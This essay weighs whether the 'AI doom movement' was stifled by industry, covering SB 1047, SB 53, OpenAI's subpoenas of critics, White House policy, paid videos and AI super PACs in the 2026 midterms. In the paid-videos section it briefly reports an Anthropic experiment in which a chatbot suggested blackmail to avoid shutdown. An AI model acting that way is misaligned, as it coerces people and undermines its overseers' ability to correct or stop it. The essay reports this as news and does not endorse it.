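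The name "Silicon Valley" for the bill's opponents fits a16z, Y Combinator, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill. Wiener's office also said tech workers favoured the bill even more than the general public did. "Doom movement" is a worse fit for the bill's sponsors, who told Lovely they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction.

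"Stifled" is the largest claim, because it implies that the movement would have got further if nobody had suppressed it. Two other writers judged the same year and gave different reasons for the movement's losses. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* appeared on 16 May, after the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. Axios said accelerationists controlled the industry's money and direction, which is close to TechCrunch's headline. It also said the public had grown used to the limits of AI tools and found the catastrophe scenarios less believable, which would explain the losses without any suppression. The verdict was a fair account of what AI companies were building but a poor forecast about law, since the California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 five days later.

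In Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* (2024), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of AI safety advocates, blames the advocates for the backlash. Some groups had proposed a twenty-year pause, or bans on open models broad enough to cover systems already in use. Weiss-Blatt argues that such demands, and SB 1047's strict liability provisions, alarmed academics and startup founders, who then united against the bill. The piece puts the advocates' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, at $1.6 billion, including a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to a single institute. That total makes it hard to argue that rich investors defeated a poorly funded group.

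Anthropic's letter, a friendlier source, gives this account some support. The company thought SB 1047 had drawn so much opposition partly because the bill's supporters "underrated" the burden of badly designed rules until very late. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) likewise advised supporters of safety regulation to tailor future efforts. But SB 1047 did not include the most extreme proposals on Weiss-Blatt's list. It didn't ban models of any size or require a licence. Weiss-Blatt doesn't show that those proposals turned anyone against the bill.

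The votes offer some evidence of industry influence. Between May and August, the number of senators voting no rose from one to nine, even though amendments had weakened the bill. The industry campaign probably persuaded some of them, with help from the members of Congress. But it did not come close to defeating the bill in either house, so if industry did stifle SB 1047, it did so by influencing Governor Newsom, who vetoed it.

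To show that, one would need to know who lobbied Newsom, what they told him and whether he changed his mind. He had voiced doubts before the best-known parts of the campaign, the letters from Y Combinator and a16z. At an AI symposium in May, he warned legislators not to "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object", The Markup reported. Opponents of the bill were already speaking at such events, so they may still have influenced him. Even proof of lobbying would not rule out a sincere judgement, since an investor's argument could have convinced him.

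The overreach explanation is easier to test, because critics who objected to particular provisions should have softened when Wiener removed them, as Anthropic did. a16z's letter predates the August amendments, so it can't show whether they made a difference. But OpenAI and the NetChoice coalition opposed the bill even after the amendments, and they objected to state regulation of model development itself. Overreach may have widened the opposition, but it doesn't explain theirs. SB 53, a narrower bill on the same risks that the legislature sent Newsom in 2025, is a better test of all three explanations.

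## 2025 and 2026: how the verdict has aged

### Washington in early 2025

The first months of 2025 made TechCrunch's year-end headline look right. On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked a Joe Biden order that had required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. His arguments resembled those investors had used against SB 1047. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it took off, and that his administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students".

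At the summit, more than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration that called for AI to be safe, open and ethical, among other things. The United States did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), and PBS noted that Britain also declined. Sam Altman, who had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier, said in an interview that Europe didn't need more regulation, though he added that Europeans should decide. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, praised Vance for rejecting Europe's precautionary approach.

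David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the advocates themselves. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his phrase "doomer industrial complex", which echoes Eisenhower's warning about the arms industry and implies that the fear of AI is a business.

By this point safety advocates had clearly lost the White House's support. That is weak evidence that Silicon Valley had beaten them in 2024, because Americans had many reasons to elect Trump that had nothing to do with AI.

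### SB 53

Safety advocates did better in California. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require a shutdown capability or a yearly audit. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, whereas a developer could have been fined $10 million or more for a first violation of SB 1047.

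People had blamed the defeats of 2024 on industry pressure, the advocates' own overreach, or a public that no longer believed in catastrophe. SB 53 fits the overreach explanation best, since a bill about the same risks became law once it asked for much less. It fits the explanation about public disbelief worst, because legislators had now twice passed bills about catastrophe. Industry pressure did not stop California from legislating, but it may still explain why the law is so mild, since the state gave up the duties companies had disliked most.

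The new law also casts some doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. He had objected to rules based on a model's size and cost, yet SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the vetoed bill, and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Either he had changed his mind about size, or he cared less about it than about how much the bill required of developers.

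In October, Sacks accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means a company bends regulation to serve itself, usually at the expense of competitors. Andreessen had made the same charge in 2023 against those he called "Bootleggers". It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that asks for rules, but SB 53 would do little to shut out startups, since hardly any reach its threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic could still gain a smaller advantage, because it already published safety policies and rivals that didn't would have more work to do.

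### The subpoenas

That autumn, two nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI said the company had subpoenaed them for documents. One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had sponsored SB 1047 and helped draft SB 53. Its lawyer Nathan Calvin said a sheriff had delivered the subpoena to his home, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked who funded Encode and whether the group had been in contact with Elon Musk.

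Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, and Encode had also criticised the conversion. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. He also alleged that OpenAI had asked Newsom to "gut" the bill by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating their models.

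Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described a nearly identical demand, which also covered his group's communications with journalists. He pointed out that regulators in California and Delaware were about to decide on OpenAI's conversion. He wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had become part of the case by siding with Musk early in the dispute. He said that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics, and that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

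Kwon's answer explains the questions about Musk's money well enough. It is less convincing on the demand for correspondence about SB 53. That correspondence would be relevant only if OpenAI suspected Musk was behind the bill, and The Decoder mentions no evidence that he was. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that has to hand over its correspondence with legislators and journalists will find it harder to do its work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought the company had a legitimate part to play in debates on regulation and that Musk was trying to harm it. He still wrote publicly, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that "this doesn't seem great".

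### TechCrunch's second headline

On 17 October 2025 TechCrunch published "Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates", also by Maxwell Zeff. The year-end headline had called these people the "AI doom movement", which is close to their opponents' name for them, but the new one used a name that many of them would accept. The verb also changed from "stifled", which implies that the movement had already been suppressed, to "spooks", which implies that its members were frightened but still active.

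Both headlines name "Silicon Valley" as the actor, and the label fits the events of that October no better than it fitted those of 2024. Sacks was a White House official by then, and his target, Anthropic, is based in San Francisco. Two headlines aren't enough to show that TechCrunch changed its editorial line, but the later wording is fairer, and after SB 53 it was also more accurate.

What follows about 2026 comes from other outlets and includes none of TechCrunch's own coverage from that year.

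### The White House reconsiders

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 companies a preview of its new model, Mythos. Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. It also reports that officials discussed an executive order that could lead to formal government review of new models before release, much like the Biden policy that Trump had scrapped, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

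The reviews went to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. When the commerce secretary announced the new name, he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The government later put export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video published with *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

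404 Media used the accelerationists' own insult, "decel", in its headline, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, and in the subheading blamed effective accelerationists for methodically bringing this on themselves. The insult is fair by Andreessen's standard, since he condemns any slowing of AI in his manifesto and a review before release can delay a model. By a more ordinary standard it is an exaggeration, because the same administration was working to give more federal agencies access to Mythos and pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state AI safety bills. It was also defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had made after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

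Safety advocates can claim some vindication from this, since large cyberattacks were among the harms SB 1047 had covered. But officials seem to have changed their minds because of what a model could do, not because an advocate persuaded them. They were also worried about people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control.

### Paid videos

Safety advocates had meanwhile turned to the general public. For about a decade, their donors had mostly funded research and efforts to persuade elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that they were now paying people who make online videos. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, but a single paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley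 required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is a very clear case of framing, and it should make safety advocates a little careful about criticizing other people's headlines.

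The campaign had yet to make existential risk a leading public concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked it lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

### Super PACs and the midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and promised to oppose politicians who "stifle innovation" (Fortune, 2025). Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

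A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, which had more than $50 million in cash by April 2026 and doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation. The contest was therefore partly between two AI companies.

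The industry's side was not clearly richer, either. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, cites a tracker that counted $27.9 million in election spending by super PACs opposed to strict regulation and $44.4 million by those in favour. Industry groups had complained about their opponents' money for some time. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a report that put past spending by a network of "doomer" donors at $5.9 billion. That figure is a poor measure of spending on AI politics because Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy at the network's centre, also funds causes such as global health.

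The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York in June 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

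It did worse in November. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of its other spending in the general election went to safe seats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races it entered. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted AI's super PACs together with the cryptocurrency industry's and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

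These results may not be a judgement on AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption or the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety and had an incentive to claim victory, still thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results.

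The clearest evidence of public opinion came from local ballots, where voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But a person can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without thinking about extinction. The accelerationists had lost a good deal of public support by the end of 2026, mostly over issues other than AI doom.

### A ban on superintelligence, and the other factions

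In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that show listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in the headline of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The midterms showed no obvious sign of a backlash against the bill, although it should provoke a large one if extreme proposals provoke backlash, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued about 2024.

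Sanders is also hard to place in either of two camps, because he is a critic of corporate power who has taken up the fear of superintelligence. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three factions, and NPR's guide to the factions rejected the two-sided picture in September 2026. Gage lists six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. She warns that labels such as "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" hide who is providing the money.

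Safety advocates also disagree among themselves. Some want to persuade AI companies to stop making their models more capable, while others want the most responsible companies to stay in the lead, which can mean helping Anthropic. Some have also worried that taking up everyday complaints about AI would draw attention away from the risk of extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that those complaints may instead get legislators to consider that risk. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit works on fairness and accountability in AI, has the opposite worry. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from the rival camps had polarised policymakers just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

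Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published a week after the midterms. They take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend things as they are. They think AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A legislator who agreed with them could support SB 53 and vote against Sanders's ban, and would fit neither the "doomer" nor the "accelerationist" label.
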